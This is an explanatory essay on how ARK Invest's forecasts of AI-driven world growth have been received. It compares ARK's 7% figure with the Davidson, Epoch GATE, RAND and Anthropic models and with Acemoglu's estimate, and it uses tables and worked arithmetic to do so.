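# How ARK Invest's forecasts of AI-driven growth have been received in the debates on explosive growth and AGI timelines

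## What ARK has forecast and who has responded

ARK Invest is an American fund manager that Cathie Wood founded in 2014 to invest in new technologies that she expects to displace older ones. It sells exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of shares traded on a stock exchange, and its flagship is the ARK Innovation ETF (ARKK). Its annual research report, *Big Ideas*, estimates the size of the markets for these technologies and how much they could add to economic growth. Brett Winton, ARK's chief futurist, presents the part on growth.

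ARK sorts the technologies into five "platforms": AI, robotics, energy storage, public blockchains and multiomics (the large-scale reading of DNA, proteins and other biological data). It expects them to speed one another up, with AI at the centre. Its main economic forecast is that world economic growth will rise as a result from about 3% a year, the average of the past 125 years, to more than 7% by 2030.

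Growth here means growth of real GDP, the inflation-adjusted value of the goods and services sold in an economy in a year. Gross world product is the sum of all countries' GDP. Researchers who study how AI might affect the economy call growth explosive when output rises by about 30% a year or more, roughly ten times the recent world rate. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ.

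Small differences between growth rates compound into large ones. An economy that grows at a rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years:

| Growth a year | Years to double | Size after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 | 1.3 times |
| 7% | 10.2 | 2 times |
| 30% | 2.6 | 14 times |
| 50% | 1.7 | 58 times |

The 7% growth ARK forecasts would be extraordinary for the world as a whole, but it is less than a quarter of the rate that counts as explosive. But in 2022 Wood also gave a figure of 30 to 50% a year, which is within the explosive range.

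### The forecasts since 2022

| Date | Forecast | Area | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2022 | Wood on Twitter: 30 to 50% a year, after AGI breakthroughs within 6 to 12 years | Not stated | A rate reached between 2028 and 2034 |
| 2022 | Wood at a conference: GDP up 50% over the next decade | World | A ten-year total |
| January 2023 | *Big Ideas 2023*: energy storage and robotics alone could add 30% to real GDP by 2030 | Not stated | An addition to the level of GDP |
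| January 2024 | *Big Ideas 2024*: from 3% to more than 7% a year | World | An average, according to ARK's newsletter |
| February 2025 | *Big Ideas 2025*: a "step change" in growth | World | No figure in press coverage |
| October 2025 | Wood on a podcast: above 7% a year within 5 to 10 years | Not stated | A rate reached by 2030 to 2035 |
| January 2026 | *Big Ideas 2026*: 7.3%, against 3.1% from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) | World | An end point for Wood, an average for Winton |

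The Deep Dive (2022), a financial news site, reproduced Wood's May 2022 post and presented it as a forecast for the United States. The post doesn't name a country, and its starting rate of 3 to 5% fits world growth better than US growth, which is usually 2 to 3%.

Wood gave a much lower forecast elsewhere that year. In an interview at the UP.Summit conference, she said she expected AI to raise global GDP by 50% over a decade, according to *ARK’s Cathie Wood Sees 50% GDP Increase Over Next Decade* (2022). Taken at face value, that is about 4% a year, whereas an economy growing at 30 to 50% a year would grow by the same amount in 12 to 19 months. The two forecasts are consistent only if AGI arrives at the late end of her range, after the decade is over. If she meant 50% on top of normal growth, the total is about 7% a year, the figure ARK later settled on.

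*Big Ideas 2023* forecasts the level of GDP. Hetzner (2023), in *ARK’s Cathie Wood predicts these innovations will soar 40% in value*, quoted the passage for *Fortune*, in which ARK wrote that storage and robotics alone could add 30% by 2030 and that AI "could dwarf both their contributions". Spread over seven or eight years, 30% is 3 to 4 percentage points a year. Added to trend growth of 3%, that brings growth close to 7% before AI software contributes anything. ARK repeated the point a year later in its newsletter *Technology Could Cause A Transformational Acceleration In Economic Growth, And More* (2024), writing that adaptive robots and robotaxis alone could deliver almost all of the acceleration. So the forecast of 30 to 50% growth depended on AGI, but the 7% forecast, at least in its early versions, did not.

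The record for 2025 is thinner. Cheesley (2025), in *Innovation Themes Set To Drive Future Growth*, relayed the "step change" without giving a number. Wood repeated the 7% figure in a podcast recorded that October, but the forecast period now extended to 2035. Shortform's *Cathie Wood on How AI Can Double GDP* (2025) summarises the podcast.

ARK's own people disagree on whether 7% is an average or an end point, and the difference matters a good deal. ARK Invest's *Big Ideas 2024* forecast that growth would accelerate "to more than 7% during the next 7 years". The following month's newsletter described this as an average over the current business cycle, higher than growth in any single year since 1950. Winton also gave an average, of more than 7% over the second half of the decade, in ARK Invest's *Big Ideas Great Acceleration* (2026), a recorded talk on the latest edition. Wood, in ARK Invest's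 *Big Ideas 2026 Overview* (2026), expected growth to accelerate "towards the 7% plus range by 2030", and called even that conservative. The chart in ARK Invest's *Big Ideas 2026* (2026) shows 7.3% at the year 2030, which favours Wood's reading. But the same report forecasts that nominal GDP (GDP before adjustment for inflation) will grow by 9% a year from 2025 to 2030, which looks like Winton's 7% average plus 2% inflation.

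If growth averages 7% from 2026 to 2030, the world economy ends up 40% larger. If growth climbs evenly from about 3% to 7.3% over those years, the gain is about 31%. At the trend rate it is 16%.

In early 2024, ARK forecast that world growth would average 7% a year over the seven years to 2030. Growth stayed a little above 3% in 2024 and 2025, so reaching that average would now require about 8.5% a year from 2026 onwards. Winton kept the 7% rate but moved the starting year, which in effect lowers ARK's forecast for the size of the world economy in 2030 by about 7%.

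One figure in the 2026 edition is for the United States alone. ARK calculates that household robots could raise American growth from 2–3% to 5–6% a year if they reached 80% of homes in five years. The 7% forecast is for the world, and ARK was still presenting it that way at its summit in Florida in May 2026, according to Business Observer's *Big ideas percolate at St. Pete tech events*. ARK's forecast is far above those of mainstream forecasters. In the upside case of the IMF's *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech Driven Boom* (2026), AI raises global activity by 0.3% in 2026, while ARK expects technology to add about 4 percentage points to growth every year.

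### Who has responded

The most serious outside mention comes from Tim Harford (2025), whose September *Financial Times* column, *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, compares three estimates of how fast an economy with AI could grow. ARK forecasts 7% a year. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has suggested more than 20% once certain preconditions are met. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, expects AI to add about 0.1 percentage points to annual growth over the next few years. Harford commented drily on the range, "If you want press coverage, make it a big one." Acemoglu's forecast would shorten the world economy's doubling time by about nine months, compared with thirteen years for ARK's.

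Harford then calculated that at 7% growth, people who have children at thirty could expect those children to grow up eight times richer than they were. China, Japan and South Korea sustained such growth for long periods while catching up with richer countries, but it would be new for the richest economies. At 20%, Harford says the children would be about 500 times richer, though thirty years at exactly 20% gives a factor of about 240.

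Harford's column doesn't examine ARK's argument and uses ARK mainly as a point on the scale, but his historical example is relevant to it. At the end of the 1960s, an economist could have pointed to a growing population, the spread of universities, computers that helped to design better computers and an internet on the horizon, and predicted that growth in the leading economies was about to double. Instead, American growth slumped after 1970. ARK predicts rather more than a doubling, and it too reasons from a list of promising technologies that reinforce one another. Harford grants that there are reasons to think this time could be different. The obstacles he describes are weak links, which can hold back an otherwise excellent system, and the tendency of spending to shift towards services that are hard to make more productive.

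Wood's 2022 post met with ridicule. One person on Twitter asked ARK for research on anything growing 30 to 50% a year ("any country/any planet works"). Another noted that nominal GDP can grow that fast during hyperinflation, and others brought up Wood's wrong forecast of the oil price. According to TipRanks' *Cathie Wood Trolled for Her Tweet on General AI*, critics blamed this kind of thinking for the losses of ARK's funds and asked how anyone could predict when AGI would arrive when timing the market over a few months is so hard. Most of this was heckling, but Mike Regan, in a reply that The Deep Dive reproduced, asked how AGI would "fundamentally double ALL productivity every 2 yrs". Regan's arithmetic is right, and so is the emphasis on "ALL", because a forecast of 30 to 50% growth has to account for the whole economy, including the parts that AI improves least. Wood had written that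 ARK "must share more of our research" on AGI, but none of the later forecasts in the table returns to 30 to 50%.

The financial and technology press has mostly repeated ARK's forecasts. CleanTechnica's *Are You Ready To Invest In Disruptive Innovation?* (2024) recommended the 2024 edition for its "heady thoughts" and listed the 7% growth forecast among them. Johnson (2024), in *8 Big Claims in Cathie Wood's ARK Invest Outlook*, was more sceptical and advised readers of Morningstar, a firm that rates funds, to take the ideas with "a bigger grain of salt". The eight claims Johnson discusses range from bitcoin to hypersonic flight but do not include the growth forecast, arguably the boldest in ARK's report.

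ARK has admirers too. *Big Ideas 2026* (2026), from entrepreneur Peter Diamandis's newsletter Metatrends, calls Wood "remarkably right" and discloses that she has been on the faculty of his summit.

People who debate explosive growth and AGI timelines rarely mention ARK. A few searches of the forum LessWrong, the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum and Zvi Mowshowitz's writing on AI found no post that names ARK, Wood or Winton. Such posts may still exist, there or on blogs the searches did not cover, such as Marginal Revolution and Astral Codex Ten. The growth model Mowshowitz discusses in *On Not Feeling the AGI* is Epoch AI's, and the economist Tom Cunningham's list of growth forecasts omits ARK.

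One comment on the EA Forum suggests that ARK has attracted little notice there. A commenter on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a post from late 2025, had read every analyst report they could find and wrote that they had not seen AGI "mentioned as a serious consideration" in anything from the financial world. By then Wood's post was three years old, and ARK Invest (2024) had given a full page of *Big Ideas* to the expected number of years until AGI.

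Part of the explanation is probably that these researchers are asking about explosive growth, and 7% is too low to count. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate between Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI and the economist Matt Clancy, Besiroglu puts the chance of explosive growth at 65%, assuming that AI automates most human tasks, and Clancy puts it at 10 to 20%. Even Clancy thinks it very likely that growth will pick up somewhat, so a forecast of 7% does not bear on their disagreement. The 2022 claim would have been relevant, but it was a single post with no model that anyone could check.

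ARK itself draws on sources from these debates. The growth chart in *Big Ideas 2026* cites data from Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that published one of the main reports on explosive growth, and ARK's page on AGI uses predictions from the forecasting site Metaculus.

### ARK's interest in the forecast, and its record

ARK uses its growth forecast to help sell its funds. In the talk on the 2026 edition, Winton followed the forecast of 7% growth with the claim that "markets will follow the macros". He then raised the prospect that established companies will lose value over the next five years, and advised everybody to make sure they are "positively exposed to innovation". *Big Ideas 2026* forecasts that the market value of innovative companies and crypto assets will grow by 35% a year to 2030, while that of everything else shrinks by 4% a year. ARK's funds invest in the first group. In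 the title of its press release (2026), ARK Invest promises to help investors "Own What's Next", and InvestmentNews' *Cathie Wood's ARK Invest predicts AI, other tech's great acceleration* (2026) presented the report as guidance on where to put money. The small print under the report's charts warns readers not to rely on the forecasts.

Diamandis's newsletter gives the usual defence of ARK, that its people are betting "with real money, real models, and real conviction". This is partly right. ARK publishes dated numbers, which many commentators on AI avoid, and it loses clients and reputation in bad years. But it earns fees on money that investors hand over today partly because of a forecast for 2030, and if the forecast fails, the investors bear most of the loss. ARK's bets are also on the prices of particular shares, so nobody there owes anything if world growth in 2030 turns out to be 3%.

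ARK's record on technology is mixed. Wood was early and right about Tesla, whose market value passed $1 trillion in late 2021. On television in February 2017 she forecast that electric cars and networks of autonomous taxis would upend the car industry. Advisor Perspectives' *Cathie Wood Keeps Up Tesla Robotaxi Hopes After Six Year Letdown* (2023) judged this "half-right", since electric cars had arrived but robotaxis had not, beyond small fleets in a few cities. That verdict is now out of date, because Waymo's driverless cars give more than half a million rides a week, as *Fortune* reported in November 2026. Wood was right about the direction but too early by most of a decade. Waymo, the leader, belongs to Alphabet, while ARK still expects Tesla to win. ARK also forecast that 74 million electric cars would be sold in 2030, up from about 10 million in 2023, as *Fortune* reported in 2024. That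 forecast cannot be checked for another four years.

A forecast closer to ARK's case on growth can already be partly checked. In *The Equity Market Cap Associated with Technologically Enabled Innovation*, written for ARK, Leggi, Hartmann-Boyce and White (2021) expected the market value of innovation to grow from roughly $14 trillion to more than $200 trillion in 2030, or about 34% a year. By early 2023 ARK put the value at $13 trillion. By early 2024 it had reached about $19 trillion, compared with about $27 trillion on the path forecast in 2021. ARK kept the $200 trillion target and in 2023 raised the annual growth rate needed to reach it to 40%. *Big Ideas 2026* reports that the market value of innovation actually grew 20% a year between 2020 and 2025. That is far below the rates ARK had forecast but strong compared with the 4.3% for everything else, although ARK itself decides what counts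 as innovation. The new edition assumes 35% a year for the next five years.

ARK's ARKK fund rose 316% from its low in the Covid crash. Hetzner reported that in 2022 each of ARK's eight exchange-traded funds then lost between a third and two-thirds of its value. A fund that loses two-thirds has to triple to recover. In February 2024 Johnson counted ARK's funds among the poorest performers of the past decade, a period that includes both the boom and the crash. That judgment is nearly three years old and doesn't cover the rise in AI shares since. Fund returns also don't test a growth forecast directly, because a manager can be right about a technology and still lose money by paying too much for the shares.

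## The argument from growth history, beside the Davidson and Epoch models

ARK's case for 7% growth starts from economic history. World output grew by an average of 0.6% a year in the four centuries before 1900 and 3% a year, five times as fast, in the 125 years since. Introducing ARK Invest's *Big Ideas 2026*, Wood credited the acceleration to technologies that spread at about the same time: railways, the telephone, electricity and the internal combustion engine. In the white paper *Platforms Of Innovation*, ARK calls such a break a "techno-economic discontinuity". It presents its five platforms as the next general purpose technologies, which, like electricity, change work in most industries. ARK reasons that if one cluster of technologies multiplied growth by five, another should multiply it again. Growth of 7% or a little more needs a factor of only about two and a half, which Wood considers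 conservative.

### Testing the step

ARK's two averages contain only one step up in growth, which isn't enough to estimate how often steps come or how big the next will be. Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, goes back much further. World growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, and then a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. Extending that pattern gives 30% next, while repeating ARK's fivefold step gives 15%. Neither method gives ARK's 7%, so the factor of two and a half must come from somewhere else, and the history mainly makes it look modest.

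The 0.6% figure also averages over a long rise in growth. Davidson puts world growth at about 0.3% in 1400 and 3% by 1900, and it seems to have risen throughout the centuries between. An economy that grows by 0.3% a year for three centuries and by 1.5% a year in the fourth also averages 0.6%, but a move to 3% would only double its latest growth rate. The more gradual the rise, the less of it ARK can attribute to cars and electric motors, which had barely spread by 1900.

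Part of the rise came from faster population growth. The world's population grew from about 1.6 billion in 1900 to about 8 billion now, or 1.3% a year, compared with about 0.3% a year over the previous four centuries. The difference accounts for roughly 1 of the 2.4 percentage points in ARK's step. Population growth has since fallen below 1% a year, so it will contribute less to the next step. For the world economy to grow by 7% a year, output per person would have to grow by more than 6% a year, about three times as fast as now.

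The American record is the hardest part of growth history for ARK to explain. Income per head in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, with no lasting change of pace. Electricity, the car, the telephone and the computer all arrived in that period, and the United States was at or near the front in all of them. If clusters of technologies cause steps in growth, US growth should have stepped up at least once in that time. Each new wave may have been needed just to keep growth at 2%, but then ARK's five platforms might also only maintain that rate.

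ARK's argument has some academic support. Most papers on very long-run growth describe a structural change around the industrial revolution, and Davidson accepts that a single step of this kind may fit the data. He adds that anyone who believes in past steps has to explain why there could never be another. That is a fair reason not to rule out 7% growth, but it gives little support for expecting it by 2030.

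### Davidson's feedback loop

Davidson and ARK start from much the same history, but Davidson adds a mechanism. For most of history, more output meant more food and so more people. More people had more ideas, and better ideas raised output again. Any number of people can use the same idea at once, so an economy that doubles its workers and machines can copy every factory and double its output. If it also doubles its technology, output more than doubles.

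Around 1880 the loop ended in the richer countries. Families had fewer children as they became better off, so extra output made people richer but no longer led to a larger population. Growth stopped accelerating soon afterwards. On this account, the steady 3% growth that ARK attributes to a technological leap is what remained after an older acceleration ended.

A simple equation for the production of ideas shows how this works:

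g = θ × R^λ / A^φ

Here *A* is the level of technology, *g* is its yearly growth rate, *R* is the number of researchers and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help, given that some duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ measures how much harder new ideas become to find as old ones accumulate. For *g* to stay constant, *R* has to keep growing. In the long run, technology grows at λ/φ times the growth rate of *R*.

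Suppose that λ and φ are both 1, that research employs a fixed share of the workforce, and that output is technology times workforce. If technology and the workforce each grow by 1.5% a year, output grows by about 3%. This continues indefinitely if the human population keeps growing at 1.5%. If the population stops growing, technology growth slows, falling to 0.75% a year by the time the level of technology has doubled.

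Now replace the people with AI systems that can do any job, and let the economy spend a fixed share of its output on building more of them. Better technology means more output per worker, which pays for faster growth of the workforce, which speeds up research:

| Year | Technology (start = 1) | Workforce (start = 1) | Growth of output a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3% |
| 43 | 2 | 2.5 | 4.9% |
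| 62 | 3 | 5 | 7% |
| 88 | 8 | 32.5 | 18% |
| 95 | 13.3 | 89 | 30% |

The dates depend entirely on the starting values, and a real AI workforce could grow much faster than 1.5% a year from the outset. The shape of the growth path matters more than the dates. Growth passes 7% and keeps rising, whereas ARK forecasts a step up to a new plateau. In this example output would become infinite after about 105 years, which is impossible. Davidson replies that every growth model applies only within limits, and that this one could still be informative until physical constraints slow growth.

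His conditions are demanding, since AI would have to speed up automation across a very wide range of tasks, including research and putting new technologies to use. In one model he discusses, automating a fixed set of tasks raises growth only for a while, and faster growth lasts only if automation keeps spreading. ARK claims that robotaxis and adaptive robots could deliver almost all of the acceleration by themselves. They might raise growth for some years, which would be enough for a 2030 forecast, but in that model the increase wouldn't last.

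Davidson puts the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10%. He multiplies a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of more than one third that it then leads to explosive growth. These are lower bounds, and in an appendix he gives his own estimate as about 30%. Wood's 2022 forecast of 30 to 50% growth is much closer to this line of thought than the 7% forecast is. But Wood expected such growth by 2034 and gave no probability, while Davidson thought it would probably not happen even by 2100.

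Davidson also takes seriously what he calls the "standard story", in which growth stays near its recent trend, rises modestly or slows down. In the survey he relies on, every expert was 90% confident that growth of income per head would average less than 5% a year to 2100, and their mean estimate was 2.1%. Davidson discounts this result somewhat because the experts were neither asked about AI nor shown the longer history of growth. The newer survey *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* did cover AI, but its median forecast for American growth was still only 2.5% a year, among employees of AI companies as well as academic economists. Without very advanced AI, Davidson leans towards slower growth, because the population, and probably the number of researchers, will grow more slowly.

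One of Davidson's corrections applies directly to ARK. Researchers have fitted models of accelerating growth to the whole of economic history, and David Roodman's version gives 2043 as the median date for the first year of explosive growth. But such models typically imply that the world economy should already be growing by about 7% a year, which it isn't. Davidson anchored the calculation to actual recent growth, which delayed the predicted explosion by about 40 years. A forecaster who derives 7% growth from the long-run curve is therefore relying on models that already overestimate current growth.

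Economists and other researchers who reviewed drafts of the report in depth did not all interpret the history the same way. Davidson thought growth was already accelerating before the industrial revolution, but Ben Garfinkel, one of the reviewers, analysed the question at greater length and reached a different conclusion. Roodman, another reviewer, had found that growth around the industrial revolution was faster than his own model could easily explain. Both findings favour a step over a smooth acceleration. Evidence from five regions that were cut off from one another for some 10,000 years supports a smooth acceleration instead, because the regions that started with more people had more advanced technology by 1500. But five regions is a small sample, and the oldest data are very uncertain.

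### Epoch AI's review and the GATE model

Researchers at Epoch AI extended the same mechanism. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed the arguments in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, and Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, take two routes to explosive growth from that review. The first is Davidson's, in which a workforce that can expand with output restores increasing returns. The second doesn't need increasing returns. Even if doubling workers and machines only doubles output, an economy that can expand both by 30% a year will grow by 30% a year. A stock of AI systems might grow that fast, though no human population can.

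GATE, which Erdil began, turns the idea into a simulation. Its full name is the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, and the technical paper, *GATE* (2025), divides it into three modules:

1. The AI development module turns investment into "effective compute", the number of calculations that chips can perform multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Research on chips and software follows an equation of the same form as the one above, with limits added for physics and rising costs for rapid expansion.
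2. The automation module turns effective compute into the share of economic tasks that AI can do, and into a number of digital workers.
3. The macroeconomic module combines digital workers, people and capital to produce output. Part of the output goes back into AI, and the loop starts again.

Epoch AI documents the default value of each parameter and the reason for it. By default, AI can do every task once a training run reaches about 10^36.5 calculations, counting better software as well as more chips. That is roughly 60 billion times the largest run at the start of the simulation. Epoch's range for the threshold is 10^33 to 10^41, a factor of 100 million. Its default for λ/φ in chip research is 5.2. If this ratio stays above 1, progress accelerates until physical limits start to slow it.

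In the model's default simulation, according to Potlogea and Ho, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and it becomes explosive at 50 to 70%. Tasks depend on one another, so those that AI can't do hold back the rest, but by less than Epoch's researchers had expected. The researchers then added three constraints: investors who doubt that full automation is possible, developers who can't capture all the benefits of their research, and workers who can't change jobs. With all three included, growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks.

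By these standards 7% is small, and someone who accepts GATE would easily believe that growth will reach ARK's rate at some point. But GATE doesn't support ARK's date, because its default path reaches 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. The model's optimal AI investment for 2025 was also $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output and fifty times the $500 billion commitment to OpenAI's Stargate project. Potlogea and Ho conclude that actual investment may well be too low. That is possible, but such a large gap between the model and investors' behaviour is at least as likely to mean that the model leaves out something important.

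Epoch says that GATE's results are not its forecasts, and its researchers' own views were far more cautious. In a discussion described in *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil's median date for American growth to pass 5% a year was about 2055 to 2060, and his colleague Matthew Barnett's was 2035 to 2040. Erdil, who started the most bullish of these models, thus expected the United States to take about three decades to pass a rate that ARK expects the whole world to have passed by 2030. A later conversation among Epoch's staff, Epoch AI's *AI in 2040*, included a forecast of 10% annual growth by 2035. The participants joked that economists would think this insanely high and AI researchers would think it insanely low.

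The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed GATE for Epoch, praised its treatment of AI progress and recommended publication. His main criticism was that the model fixes how strongly people and AI depend on each other, when that relationship will probably change as AI improves. An AI that starts by doing routine work for an experienced employee might later supervise or replace that employee. Golub thought many of the qualitative results might not hold under such a change. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Not Feeling the AGI*, worried more that the model leaves out regulatory, legal and social obstacles, which matter most if AI progress stays gradual. But GATE also omits technical progress outside AI, which would make growth faster still.

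### Two newer models and ARK's number

Two newer studies produce figures close to ARK's, and both are easy to misread as support for its forecast. In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research institute RAND, Sytsma (2025) simulated advanced economies from 2025 to 2045 under two extreme assumptions. In "Tool World" AI only assists people, while in "Agent World" it can replace any worker or researcher and can multiply. Annual growth averaged 3.8 percentage points higher in Agent World than in Tool World, almost exactly what ARK expects technology to add.

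But the 3.8 points are the gap between two imagined futures, and Tool World grows only about 0.2 points faster than the baseline. The median gap is lower, at 2.6 points, because a few runs with runaway growth pull up the average. Agent World grows by 4 to 6% a year on average, which is less than ARK's 7%, even though Sytsma assumes safe AI, no political resistance and no disruption as AI replaces workers. He describes the result as an upper bound on the potential gains, not a prediction. The most dramatic acceleration comes after 2040, in runs where AI agents make up more than 90% of researchers. ARK expects a similar gain within four years for the whole world, including countries with far less computing power.

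The other study looks at the same years as ARK. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the research institute of the AI company Anthropic, model the American economy to 2030:

| Scenario | American GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher | Less than half a point faster by 2030 |
| Substantial | 8.3% higher | Twice the normal rate |
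| Extreme | 32% higher | 15% a year by 2030 |

On the same scale, if growth climbs evenly to the 7.3% ARK forecasts, the world economy would be 13% larger in 2030 than at trend growth. If growth averages 7%, it would be 21% larger. Both figures fall between the substantial and extreme scenarios. In the extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, that scenario would probably require self-improving AI and rapid adoption.

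The comparison isn't quite fair to ARK, because Korinek and colleagues leave out robotics, which ARK counts on heavily. But they model a rich country, where AI should spread faster than in the world as a whole. They attach no probabilities to their scenarios, so the extreme one shows what 15% growth would require, not how likely it is. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reported that the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas have dismissed predictions of double-digit growth in the next decade.

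In the Anthropic model, faster research raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030, even in the extreme scenario, because research still depends on physical work that AI can't do and because new ideas take time to add up. Korinek and colleagues think this is probably an underestimate, since they leave out some of the feedback between research and automation. Still, the result suggests that Davidson's loop would add little to growth by 2030, and that growth of 7% by then would have to come almost entirely from putting machines to work.

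### The three methods compared

| | ARK | Davidson | GATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated assumptions | Five technologies arrive together and cause a step in growth, as around 1900; the size of the step doesn't follow from the history | AI can replace people in most tasks, including research; more than a 30% chance of this in time for explosive growth by 2100 | AI can do every task given enough effective compute; each parameter has a default value and a reason |
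| Feedback from research | The technologies speed one another up, and growth settles at a higher rate | More ideas, more output, more AI workers, more ideas; growth keeps rising until something stops it | Output pays for better chips and software, which automate more tasks; no technical progress outside AI |
| Uncertainty | One central figure, which Wood calls conservative | More than 10%, or about 30%, for explosive growth by 2100; stagnation is also plausible | Wide ranges for the parameters and three optional brakes; Epoch does not treat the results as forecasts |
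| Reproducibility | Anyone can check the historical averages, but they don't yield 7% | Equations, data sources and outside reviews are public; the final probabilities rest on judgment | Equations and defaults are public, and anyone can run the model online |

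## From investment and robots to 7% growth, and why economists expect less

If faster research adds little to output by 2030, ARK's extra growth has to come from people buying machines and putting them to work. Winton (2026), in *ARK Big Ideas 2026*, lists four ways in which this could raise GDP:

1. Companies invest more. Cash that sat on their balance sheets goes into data centres, software and robotaxis.
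2. The investment earns a higher return. A robotaxi, for example, would cover about eight times the distance of a private car.
3. Unpaid work becomes a paid service. GDP includes taxi rides but leaves out the driving people do for themselves, which Winton values at over $4 trillion a year in the United States.
4. People gain time, some of which they spend on paid work.

ARK calculates that investment could add 1.9 percentage points a year to world growth over the next decade. The other 2.3 points of the rise from 3.1% to 7.3% have to come from the remaining channels, for which ARK gives no separate figures.

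Even the 1.9 points would be hard to achieve. Spending on equipment adds directly to growth only while the spending keeps rising. After that, the gain depends on what the equipment earns. At a return of 10% a year, 1.9 points of growth would require extra investment of 19% of GDP every year, on top of the roughly 25% the world invests now. At a 20% return, it would require an extra 9.5%. Chips also become obsolete within a few years, so part of the spending only replaces old ones.

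Still, investment is the channel with the best evidence. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) cites an estimate that AI-related capital spending added 1.39 percentage points to American growth over the four quarters to September 2026. That estimate covers one boom year in the country where AI investment is most concentrated. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* summarises a model of how large a productivity boom would have to be to justify the AI companies' investment plans. In its moderate case, GDP is 5 percentage points higher by 2030, or a little over 1 point a year. The model's highest figure is 58 points, but the higher cases depend on further, speculative booms.

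### The household robot

Winton illustrates the other channels with a humanoid robot in an American home. The average homeowner now pays $2,600 a year for cleaners, electricians and the like, and does upkeep and care worth another $65,000 without pay. With a robot, the household's contribution to GDP has four parts:

| Component | Dollars a year | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the robot, spread over its life | 20,000 | Mainly chores the owner used to do unpaid |
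| Running costs, for work that replaces paid services | 3,600 | Services GDP already counted, at $2,600 |
| Owner's freed time, half of it spent in paid work | 31,000 | New output |
| Running costs, for chores nobody did before | 7,100 | New output |
| Total | 61,700 | |

Winton called this a more than 30-fold increase, but it is about 24-fold. Subtracting the $2,600 leaves a gain of $59,100. Multiplied by 90 million homeowning households, that comes to $5.3 trillion, or about 18% of a $30 trillion economy. ARK rounds it up to $6 trillion and 20%. If 80% of these homes bought a robot within five years, ARK's rounded figure would add 3 points a year to growth, which is how Winton gets from 2–3% to 5–6%. So the arithmetic roughly works. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

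| Assumption | Points added to US growth a year |
|---|---|
| ARK's rounded total, five years to reach 80% of homes | 3.0 |
| The components as ARK lists them | 2.7 |
| The same, but adoption takes fifteen years | 0.9 |
| Five years, but owners take all their freed time as leisure | 1.3 |
| The same, without counting chores that only moved from owner to robot | 0.3 |

More than half of the gain comes from homeowners taking on paid work. At an average wage of about $36 an hour, earning $31,000 would take each household about 17 hours a week. With robots in 72 million homes, Americans would work about a fifth more paid hours than they do now. Many homeowners are retired, and employers would have to offer these extra hours while AI and robots were taking over much of the work. Winton doesn't seem fully convinced either. In ARK Invest's recorded talk, he said that people riding in robotaxis could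 work, or could watch Netflix, "which they'll likely do". He argued that watching Netflix also helps the economy, but subscribers pay the same however much they watch.

Another third of the gain, about $21,000, is housework that GDP didn't count before. The economist Arthur Pigou observed a century ago that national income falls when a man marries his housekeeper, and ARK's robot has the opposite effect. The rise in GDP overstates how much more the household has, because the house is no cleaner than before. Building the robot is still real production, and an owner who no longer has to vacuum is better off. But if GDP had always included housework, the same robot would raise the household's output by only a little over half, from about $68,000 to about $106,000.

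The effect on GDP also depends on the robots' price. ARK assumes that people will pay $20,000 a year for a robot, but the Norwegian company 1X already rents one out for $499 a month, as Fortune (2026) reported. If competition kept prices near that level, owners would gain $14,000 a year in value that wouldn't be counted in GDP. Building a robot in China also adds to Chinese rather than American GDP.

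Adoption is the weakest assumption. A Bank of America forecast reported by *Fortune* expects makers to ship 90,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030. With steady growth in between, the total over the five years would be about 2.4 million for all uses. ARK's example requires 30 times as many in American homes alone. Factories and warehouses will come first, and *Fortune* described the household humanoid as "a 2040s story". ARK's own timetable also conflicts with its 2030 forecast. Winton expects investment in humanoid robots to come in the 2030s, and the slides suggest that Tesla's robot might reach human-level ability only around 2030, which is too late for it to be in most homes by then.

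Even on ARK's assumptions, the boost would be temporary. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, compare some inventions to the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only until everyone had it. Output stayed higher, but growth returned to its old rate. The household robot is this kind of invention, but ARK expects the normal rate of growth itself to change.

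### Acemoglu's calculation

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) is the best-known case for a small effect. It estimates the gain in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Acemoglu uses a result known as Hulten's theorem:

TFP gain ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

About 20% of American work tasks, weighted by their value, are exposed to AI. Acemoglu assumes that companies can profitably automate 23% of these within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. AI saves 27% of the labour cost on each, and since labour is a little over half of total cost, the total cost falls by 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a TFP gain of 0.66% over ten years. An earlier draft, with a slightly larger cost saving, gave 0.71%. Liang (2026), in *谁想体验一把集体失业？* ("Who wants to try mass unemployment?"), compares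 this gain of less than 0.07% a year with normal American TFP growth of 1 to 1.5%. Extra investment brings the effect on GDP to roughly 1% over the decade, which is the 0.1 points a year that Harford quoted.

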